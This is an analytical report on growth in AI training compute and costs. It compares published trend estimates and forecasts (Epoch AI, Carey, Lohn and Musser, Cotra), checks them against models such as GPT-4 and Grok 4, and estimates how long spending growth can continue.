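| Buying the hardware outright | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x | 40 |

Using cloud prices makes the estimated costs about twice as high on average, but the growth rate stays almost the same. Leaving out TPUs changes the growth rate more. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what these chips cost Google to produce, and that estimate is less certain than a market price. The spending formula gives 4.2 / 1.38 = 3.0x a year for 2018 to May 2024, which matches the rate without TPUs. This makes sense because the price-performance figure comes from GPUs, but the interval is wide, so the close match could be luck.

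For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the study also estimated the cost of the whole development effort. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, including equity, while computing hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The study assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final training run. That range looks low for recent years, because GPT-4.5's final run cost a small fraction of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024, although that spending also covered other models.

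Newer cost data are less complete. Poleg charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That is about 2.0x a year up to the chart's latest update in July 2026. If Grok 4 set the record in July 2025, the rate up to then was 2.7x a year. Both rates are below Epoch AI's 3.5x, but the database has cost estimates for only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing.

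Company budgets have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If final training runs cost 3.5x more each year, they don't necessarily take up a growing share of these budgets.

The purchase price of the hardware determines who can attempt a run. The largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They can still use such hardware if another company buys it and rents it to them, but then the rental price matters more to them.

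### One era of spending or several

Researchers disagree about whether a change in spending explains the unusually large systems that appeared from late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that big companies had begun to pay for "flagship" models at prices earlier trends would not have predicted. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted a lot of media attention, which might have justified their cost, and OpenAI could recover some of GPT-3's cost by selling access to it.

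The quoted costs don't show a lasting rise in budgets, though. They fall from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero to a rough estimate of $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3, as they might if DeepMind had made one exceptional investment in Go. The cost study by Cottier and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because it starts in October 2015, just after the large-scale group begins, and so has no earlier costs to compare with.

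Epoch AI tentatively offers a different explanation, which it calls a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers used far less compute than was available. Once they saw that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly by adding a few more GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed.

Grok 4 used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet and cost about $500 million. If price-performance improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year between them, AlexNet used up only roughly $30 worth of hardware, so spending at that scale was easy to double. By comparison, a run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy about 100 V100 chips for a month at 30% utilisation, and one the size of GPT-3 would need more than 3,000. The 10^22 threshold is therefore roughly where a developer would have to start planning a cluster specifically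 for the run.

Sevilla and colleagues listed other possible causes of slower growth among the largest systems. One was the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price, but it came too late to explain a slowdown that Epoch AI dates to around 2018. Another was the difficulty of splitting a large model across many chips, which often takes a dedicated engineering team. This difficulty fits the overhang explanation well because it arises only once a run outgrows a small cluster.

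A third view is that a single steady process fits the record just as well. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for record-setting systems doubled every 7.2 months in 2009–2016 and every 7.5 months in 2016–2022, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. But the second trend line starts about 300 times higher than where the first ends, so the level jumped while the growth rate barely changed. The size of that jump is very uncertain because there are only seven systems in the first period and nine in the second.

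*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that could produce steady growth. Investment pays for larger machines, which produce better AI systems, and these attract users and more investment. If the money available grows by the same proportion in each round, spending rises exponentially without any change of era. This cycle could plausibly explain growth in the 2020s, but few AI systems earned enough in the early 2010s for it to explain growth then.

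To decide between the explanations, researchers would need the chip count and cost of each large run from about 2012 to 2020. If company budgets created the large-scale group, cost per run should jump around 2015 at a few firms and keep rising at the old pace elsewhere. If there was an overhang, the number of chips should rise quickly until runs fill the largest available clusters, regardless of who pays, and then grow more slowly. If growth was a single steady process, neither change should appear once the same kinds of systems are counted throughout.

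The chip counts published so far support the overhang explanation. OpenAI reported that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* gives 800 GPUs for Google's Neural Architecture Search in 2016 and 16,384 for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The count rose at least 100-fold by 2016, but only about 20-fold over the next eight years. However, the 2016 project trained thousands of small networks, which are much easier to spread over 800 chips than one large network is.

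Training compute for language models kept growing quickly until GPT-3, which used about 30 times 10^22 FLOP. This is evidence against a fixed limit at 10^22 FLOP. If there was a limit, it must have risen as companies built larger clusters. That would also connect the overhang to the funding explanation, since researchers who had used up the cheap capacity could keep expanding only if someone paid for a bigger cluster.

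### Growth of the machines

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. A leading system's total chip speed grew 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9x a year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

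The speed of company-owned machines grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for government and university machines. To compare machines with training runs, Pilz and colleagues looked only at company machines and measured their speed in the fastest number format each chip supports, which raised the growth rate to 3.0x. They then divided each large run's compute by its duration, allowing for 40% utilisation, to find the machine speed it required. That required speed grew 3.4x a year, though the difference from 3.0x isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

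Training runs may not have been growing faster than machines. In Epoch AI's decomposition, the number of chips and their speed give growth of only 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4x a year, slower than any of these rates except the one for public machines. The studies cover different models, and Pilz and colleagues estimated some training times from a trend. Their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

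According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with the computing power of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

This doesn't show that construction has sped up since the supercomputer study. Epoch AI measured speed in an 8-bit format, and the comparable rate from Pilz and colleagues is 3.0x, not 2.5x. The newer trend also covers less than two years and about ten records. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. Records also arrive unevenly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to take the lead in July and expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027.

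### How runs can outgrow clusters

A training run can grow faster than the machine it runs on if it lasts longer or takes up more of the machine:

training compute = speed of the machine × share used × utilisation × duration

Growth in the largest site's speed and in training time roughly accounts for the current growth in training compute, without any change in the share of the machine used. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If training compute grows 5x a year, the speed used for training must grow 5 / 1.4 = 3.6x a year, slightly faster than the 3.3x for the largest site. The remaining 1.1x could come from using a larger share of the machine, better utilisation or error in the estimates.

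Longer runs help only up to a point, because a developer who waits can start on a better machine. Suppose the best available cluster gets G times faster each year and the developer can't upgrade during a run. A run that starts L years before a fixed deadline performs a total amount of computation proportional to L / G^L, which is largest when

L = 1 / ln(G)

The best length for a training run is 0.84 years, or about ten months, if G = 3.3, and 13 months if G = 2.5. Progress in training methods shortens it further, because runs that start later can use better methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

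Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs and puts total growth at 4.8x a year. But if duration grows 1.4x a year, it accounts for only about a fifth of that growth by the logarithm method. The one-third figure fits the period since 2018, when measured duration growth was 1.53x a year. On the newer figures, if runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.4x a year instead of 4.8x, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.3 to 6.8 months, unless developers added computing power faster.

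One way to do that is to use a larger share of the machine. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. But developers need much of this capacity for experiments and serving users, and the largest machine may belong to a competitor. The margin may also be closer to five times, because Pilz and colleagues count the 8-bit speed of chips such as the H100, which is twice their 16-bit speed, and a training run may not use 8-bit.

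If training runs stopped getting longer while their compute kept growing 5x a year and machines got 3.3x faster each year, the share of a machine that a run used would have to grow about 1.5x a year. A run that started on a tenth of the machine would fill it in five and a half years, and one that started on a fifth would fill it in just under four. After that, the run's compute could grow only as fast as the machine's speed.

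A developer can also train one model on several clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI. Training across several data centre campuses is still uncommon, and as of June 2026 Epoch AI knew of it only for runs below the frontier. Using several campuses would let the largest run exceed the limits of a single site, but that run would still need a growing share of the world's chips.

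Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, and that the world's capacity grew 2.6x in a year. If the three companies' compute grew 5x a year while global capacity kept growing 2.6x, their share would almost double annually and reach 100% in about two years. Keeping up the pace after that would require much faster chip production. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

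## Extending the trend and checking it against what happened

A projection needs a starting system, a growth rate and a horizon. If the starting system used C₀ operations, compute grows by a factor g each year and the horizon is h years, then

projected compute = C₀ × g^h

For example, Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute kept growing 4.2x a year, Epoch AI's rate for frontier models from 2018 to May 2024, the largest run five years later would use 5 × 10^26 × 4.2^5 = 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP. Projections here without a named forecaster are calculated with this formula from published estimates.

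### How the errors build up

An error in the growth rate compounds every year. The 90% interval around the annual growth rate of 4.2x runs from 3.6x to 4.9x. Over five years, the low end gives 600-fold growth and the high end 2,800-fold, so the projections differ by a factor of about five.

The choice of method spreads the projections further, and the published interval doesn't account for this. Epoch AI's rate falls to 3.3x a year if the fit includes the two AlphaGo systems, and rises to 5.3x if it uses a single straight line for all the data since 2010. After five years, these rates give 390-fold and 4,200-fold growth, more than a tenfold difference.

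An error in the starting estimate doesn't compound. If the estimate for the first system is three times too high, the projection is three times too high at every later date. When the two errors are independent, they combine as

total error = √(starting error² + (h × yearly rate error)²)

with every error in orders of magnitude. Suppose the starting estimate is good to within a factor of three, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. The interval around 4.2x amounts to 0.067 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.33 after five years. The total is √(0.48² + 0.33²) = 0.58, a factor of 3.8 either way. The rate becomes the larger source of error only after about seven years.

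The length of the extrapolation is also uncertain, because databases date a model by its publication or release, and developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time. If compute grows 4.2x a year, a three-month shift changes the projected compute by a factor of 1.4.

Fitting the rate to a short period makes the extrapolation much less certain. With the same number of systems per year and the same scatter, halving the period makes the error in the slope 2.8 times as large. Epoch AI measured growth among notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 and got 4.4x a year, close to the 4.1x for the whole period since 2010. But the 90% interval for those 27 months ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. Extrapolated over five years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 30,000, compared with a factor of three for the interval from the longer period.

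### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months fails this kind of check. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, or 19.1 doublings, so the trend implies about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4,500 times less. Even if that estimate were 31 times too low, the limit of Epoch AI's widest error band, the projection would still be almost 150 times too high.

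OpenAI's post had only warned against assuming that the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman went further in 2018, telling a US House committee, in testimony quoted by Carey, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". He added that this required only hardware that already worked, with no breakthrough such as quantum computing. Carey called the forecast "bold" and expected private companies to run out of money for such runs by mid-2023. Five years at that pace would have meant 200,000-fold growth, but the largest known run grew about 125-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4.

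Carey also calculated how large training runs would become if the trend did continue. They would reach 7 million petaflop/s-days (6 × 10^26 FLOP) in about three and a half years, around the start of 2022. This was his middle estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. No known run came close to that size until Grok 4, seven years after Carey wrote.

### Starting from an outlier

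AlphaGo Zero is an outlier by OpenAI's estimate, so it is a poor starting point for a projection. The table shows how much training compute four starting points imply for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Starting system | Starting compute (FLOP) | Doubling every 3.4 months | Growing 4.2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^24 |
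| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^25 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^26 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |

If compute is assumed to double every 3.4 months, every starting point before GPT-3 gives an estimate thousands of times too high. So the 2018 trend fails even if the extrapolation doesn't start from AlphaGo Zero, and regardless of which estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is right.

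Once the growth rate is reasonable, the starting point matters more. Projecting growth of 4.2x a year from GPT-3 gives almost exactly GPT-4's training compute, while projecting the same growth from AlphaGo Zero gives a figure 19 times too high. A projection from a system far above the trend assumes that the record will keep rising immediately, before the rest of the field catches up.

One remedy is to extrapolate from the fitted line instead of from a single system. But the line for a running top ten gives the training compute of a typical frontier model, so a forecaster who wants the figure for the largest model has to add the usual gap between the record and the line.

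### Retrodicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

A retrodiction tests a trend by using earlier data to predict systems that are already known. In 2024 Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, assuming growth of 4x and 5x a year. The actual figures for both models fell between the two projections. Epoch AI took this as evidence that 4x to 5x described recent growth accurately, and noted that several record-setting models released in between, such as Google's PaLM, were also close to the trend.

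The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI had fitted its growth rates to data up to May 2024, which already included both models used to check the extrapolation. It also started from GPT-3 knowing that this would work. Starting from GNMT instead, the same two rates give 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP for March 2023, about three and twelve times GPT-4's compute.

Epoch AI acknowledged the first problem and asked what it would have projected using only data from before GPT-3. The growth rates up to June 2020 were 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so it would have had to allow for rates from 3x to 7x. The table includes those two rates and extends the test to Grok 4. Epoch AI published the projections for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at 4x and 5x, and the other projections use the same method.

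| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

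Epoch AI called the wider projection "reasonably consistent" with the two models. That is true, but the projection spans a factor of nearly ten for GPT-4 and about 50 for Grok 4, which makes it hard to contradict.

The frontier rate did worse than the notable-model rate, although it was the natural choice for a forecaster in June 2020 who wanted to predict the size of the largest future run. It overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 3.5 and Grok 4's by a factor of 12. The largest known run grew 4.2x a year after that date, which is outside the 90% intervals for both notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x).

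### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast published before the event is a better test, because the forecaster couldn't adjust the method to fit the outcome. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors contained such a forecast, and Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares both with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025.

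Cotra and Davidson forecast "effective compute", which multiplies compute by the gains from better algorithms. They expected it to grow about 3.6x a year, including roughly 1.3x from algorithms, which leaves about 2.8x for compute alone. Crox's figure for compute alone is also 3.6x. At these rates, the forecast for compute would be too low by a factor of three to four after five years.

Cotra's forecast was close on spending and on the price of computation, according to Astral Codex Ten, but it left out the growing length of training runs. It missed by much less than OpenAI's trend did over a similar period. Cotra had to estimate how much developers would spend and how much computation that would buy, so she couldn't simply extend a burst of growth. Crox's figures mix measured growth with projections of what companies plan to build, so the comparison is only partly with what happened.

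In December 2023 Lohn made the opposite kind of forecast, arguing that diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more. He noted that the gaps between GPT models had roughly doubled each time, and that the two most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, were about a thousand times smaller than the state of the art.

If the gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have come about 2,000 days after GPT-4, in the autumn of 2028. It came after about 880 days, and GPT-6 Astra followed some 390 days later. But release dates are a poor guide to training compute, since GPT-5 probably used less than the earlier GPT-4.5.

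Actual training runs are a better check. Gemini Ultra, which Google released in the month Lohn's brief came out, used about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and Grok 4 reached 25 times GPT-4's compute that July. The compute used in the largest known run grew 4.4x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, so growth barely slowed. Training costs also rose, from the $100 million Lohn used for GPT-4 to the $490 million Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

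Lohn's download figures did not help predict this. They cover only models that anyone can download, as he noted, and a developer may train a very large model even if most people use small ones.

He was also right that nobody was likely to train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run would have needed about 3 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, more than 50,000 times Grok 4's compute.

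### Testing the 2024 rate on Grok 4

In May 2024, fourteen months before Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a baseline for growth in training compute. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 4x a year gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Half of that period came after the recommendation, so this is a fairer test than the retrodiction. A stricter test starts from Gemini Ultra, the largest model Epoch AI knew of at the time, and gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 4x a year and 6.5 × 10^26 at 5x. The estimate for Grok 4 falls between the two.

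However, the result depended on when someone checked. In early February 2025, growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 implied a model of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but no model had an estimate above 10^26, so the trend looked nearly three times too high. Grok-3 came out later that month. A comparison on a single date can therefore wrongly suggest that a trend has failed or that it still holds.

The test also can't distinguish between similar growth rates. Over the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, growth of 3.3x a year gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP and growth of 5.3x a year gives 10 × 10^26. Both are within a factor of two of the estimate for Grok 4, but the estimate itself isn't that precise. Epoch AI based it largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch describes as "often vague".

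Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 show how uncertain the compute estimate is. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. Running at their 16-bit peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation. That is above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical, although xAI could have done some of the work in a faster 8-bit format. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26, and growth since GPT-4 would be 3.4x a year instead of 4x.

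GPT-4's compute is even less certain. At the extremes of its 31-fold error band, compute could have fallen slightly between GPT-4 and Grok 4 or grown 17x a year. Errors that large are unlikely, and the fit to many models independently supports a rate near 4x a year, but the close match between projection and estimate is partly luck.

### What the trend implies for late 2026

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4x a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Rates from 3.3x to 5.3x a year give 2.5 × 10^27 to 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. These projections differ little because they cover only 16 months, so one good compute estimate for a new record-holder would show whether growth had continued, but not its exact rate.

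No published estimate can test this yet. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The obvious candidate for a larger one is the run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said the run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no figure for training compute.

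The type of chip is public too. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that OpenAI used over 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The article at one point describes them as server racks, but Brockman, now OpenAI's president, spoke of GPUs. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so reading the figure as racks would make the total 72 times too high.

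These details are enough to estimate a rough range. Each chip has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Assumed length of Astra's run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 × 10^26 | about the same |
| 90 days | 8 × 10^26 | 1.6 times |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 times |
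| 290 days | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 times |

Extending the trend from Grok 4 at 4x a year gives 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra would be on the trend only if its training run lasted nine or ten months, or if OpenAI used many more than 100,000 chips or relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic. A three-month run on 100,000 chips would set a new record but use only a third of the compute the trend predicts. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

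In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and the question is still open (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). If training compute had grown 4x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level in January 2026. Astra may have passed it, since its chips would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but no published estimate puts any model at that level.

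Epoch AI also projects that, if current trends continue, about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This count is less sensitive to a single unusual project than a projection based on one record-holder, but it includes only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. If developers keep publishing as little as OpenAI did about Astra, the count could fall short of 30 even if they train that many.

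## Working out how long the growth can last

The cost of the largest training runs has been rising 2.4x to 3.5x a year, while the world economy grows by a few per cent. At some point developers won't be able to pay for the next increase. To estimate when, a forecaster needs the current cost of a large run, the rate at which that cost is rising and the most that anyone could spend:

years left = log₁₀(ceiling / current cost) / (growth in compute − growth in price-performance)

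Both growth rates are measured in orders of magnitude per year. The forecast depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so if costs rise 3.5x a year, raising the ceiling tenfold adds only 1.8 years. An error in the growth rate scales the whole forecast up or down.

### Carey's calculation

Carey did this calculation in July 2018, using OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Computation was also getting cheaper, by Carey's figures tenfold every 4 years over the long run and tenfold every 12 years more recently.

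Carey put the starting cost at $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and the experiments that preceded it, which was a rough compromise. DeepMind's chief executive had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, but Carey guessed that Google itself paid about a tenth of that.

Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion for a private company, close to what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in 2017. He set it at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. NASA's budget peaked at about half that share during the Apollo programme.

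Carey concluded that a company could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation another 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years. He therefore put the overall limit at 3.5 to 10 years.

One of his footnotes contains a mistake. Carey had worked out that compute took 0.969 years to grow tenfold, but he then used 0.969 as the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct number is 1 / 0.969 = 1.032. If computation gets ten times cheaper every 12 years, the time for costs to rise tenfold is

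Carey's version: 12 / (12 × 0.969 − 1) = 1.13 years

corrected version: 12 / (12 × 1.032 − 1) = 1.05 years

Carey's formula gives the wrong result when the price of computation stays constant. Costs would then rise as fast as compute, tenfold every 0.969 years, but the formula gives 1.032 years.

| | Carey's figures | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for costs to rise tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
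| Company reaches $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Government reaches $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| Extra time from 1,000-fold cheaper chips | 3.4 to 4.2 years | 3.2 to 3.8 years |
| Whole range | 3.7 to 10.2 years | 3.5 to 9.3 years |

The correction shortens every estimate by less than a year, and Carey's conclusion that nobody could have kept up growth at the 2018 rate for more than about a decade still holds. But the error is small only because 0.969 is close to 1. With a six-month doubling time, the same formula would show costs rising tenfold in about eight months, when the correct answer is two to three years.

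Carey described his limits as upper bounds, and growth slowed long before anyone reached them. The largest runs still cost a few million dollars at that point, thousands of times less than his ceiling for a company, so a shortage of money in the economy can't have been the cause. A calculation like this gives the latest date a trend can end, but the trend may well end much sooner.

### Later versions of the argument

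In 2022, Lohn and Musser kept the 3.4-month doubling time but set a much higher ceiling, the whole of US GDP. They started from a hypothetical model on the trendline at the end of 2021. Training it would have taken just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost about $450 million at Google's cloud prices. On the same basis, GPT-3 cost $1.65 million.

If the trend continued, a training run would cost as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and its cost would pass US GDP in June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026. Even if it doubled every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027.

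Their other inputs also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put the Apollo programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, or $450 billion today, and projected that the trendline would pass it in October 2024. Carey's figures give about 0.55% for all of NASA at its peak. Using that share would make the Apollo date only seven months earlier, because a fourfold difference is two doublings.

Starting from a real model instead of the trendline also makes a modest difference. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted for its release date, so starting from GPT-3 delays the date when a training run would cost as much as US GDP by about eight months, to early 2027. Changing the growth rate has a far larger effect. If compute grows 4.2x a year from GPT-3 and prices stay constant, a run won't cost that much until around the start of 2032.

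Lohn and Musser also considered whether there would be enough chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year, and calculated that by December 2025 a training run on the trendline would need three years' supply of chips, all running for three years. If their estimate of the number of chips were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

Their estimate of the world's computing power, about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second, turned out to be fairly good. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about half that many operations per second. But the training run in their calculation would have needed about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, some 3,000 times what Grok 4 used.

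A third obstacle, managing the traffic between chips, proved less serious than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought it was arguably the main barrier to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could split the work much further. The largest system they described used 4,480 GPUs, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

In its own 2022 projection, Epoch AI kept Carey's method but replaced his 3.5-month doubling time with six months. It considered three scenarios:

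| Scenario | Time for computation to get ten times cheaper | Extra time from specialised chips | How long the trend lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very little | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | about 3 years | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 years | about 18 years | 5% |

Carey's $10 million starting cost and $200 billion ceiling reproduce all three results. In the bearish case, for example, costs have to rise by 4.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 8.3 years at 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. Price-performance matters more here because compute grows more slowly. Moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic price trend adds one year to Carey's corrected government limit but four years here, before counting specialised chips.

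Epoch AI's simulation blends the fast growth rate into Moore's law, so growth starts to slow from the first year instead of stopping suddenly at the end of each scenario. That may help explain why its projection for 2025 was low. The median was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26.

In 2023 Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, worked directly from dollar costs. Across 124 systems, the cost of the final run had risen by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1x. At that rate, the most expensive run would grow from $3.27 million in 2022 to $233 billion, 1% of US GDP, in 2032. For large-scale systems alone, the cost had risen by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6x. Cottier thought growth would slow, and his preferred forecast used the lower rate from 2025 onwards, starting at $380 million. Under that forecast, the most expensive run would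 reach $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

The last column of the table compares the forecasts' growth rates alone, by showing how long costs would take to rise from $10 million to $200 billion at each rate.

| Forecast | Starting cost | Rise in cost per year | Ceiling | Date reached | Years from $10 million to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, corrected | $10 million (2018) | 6.0x to 8.9x | $200 billion | 2023 to early 2024 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
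| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | $450 million (end of 2021) | 11.5x | US GDP | June 2026 | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI, bearish | $10 million (2022) | 3.3x | $200 billion | about 2030 | 8.3 |
| Cottier, all systems | $3.27 million (2022) | 3.1x | $233 billion | 2032 | 8.8 |
| Cottier, preferred | $380 million (2025) | 1.6x | $233 billion | 2040 | 21.5 |

Cottier's two forecasts show most clearly how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. The preferred forecast starts from a much higher cost than the other trend would have reached by 2025, which alone would make the date more than a year earlier, but its slower growth delays the date by about nine years.

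The starting cost in his preferred forecast was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, but costs have risen faster than 1.6x a year. If the cost of the largest run grows from Grok 4's level at 2.4x a year, the rate in the 2024 cost study by Cottier and colleagues, it will reach $200 billion in 2032. At Epoch AI's current figure of 3.5x a year, it will get there in 2030.

Those dates are based on the cost of a single training run, but buying the whole machine costs far more. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, for a time the largest known, cost about $35 billion (Epoch AI), well above Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company. If costs keep growing at 1.9x a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers, a single site would cost $200 billion around the end of 2028.

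### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that growth could slow before the money runs out because bigger projects take longer. Investors don't know how much a far larger model would earn, so they would rather pay for one step and see the returns before deciding on the next. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion in hardware. Scaling that up a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion, with no assurance of good returns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

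As the steps get bigger, so does the lead time, the wait between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
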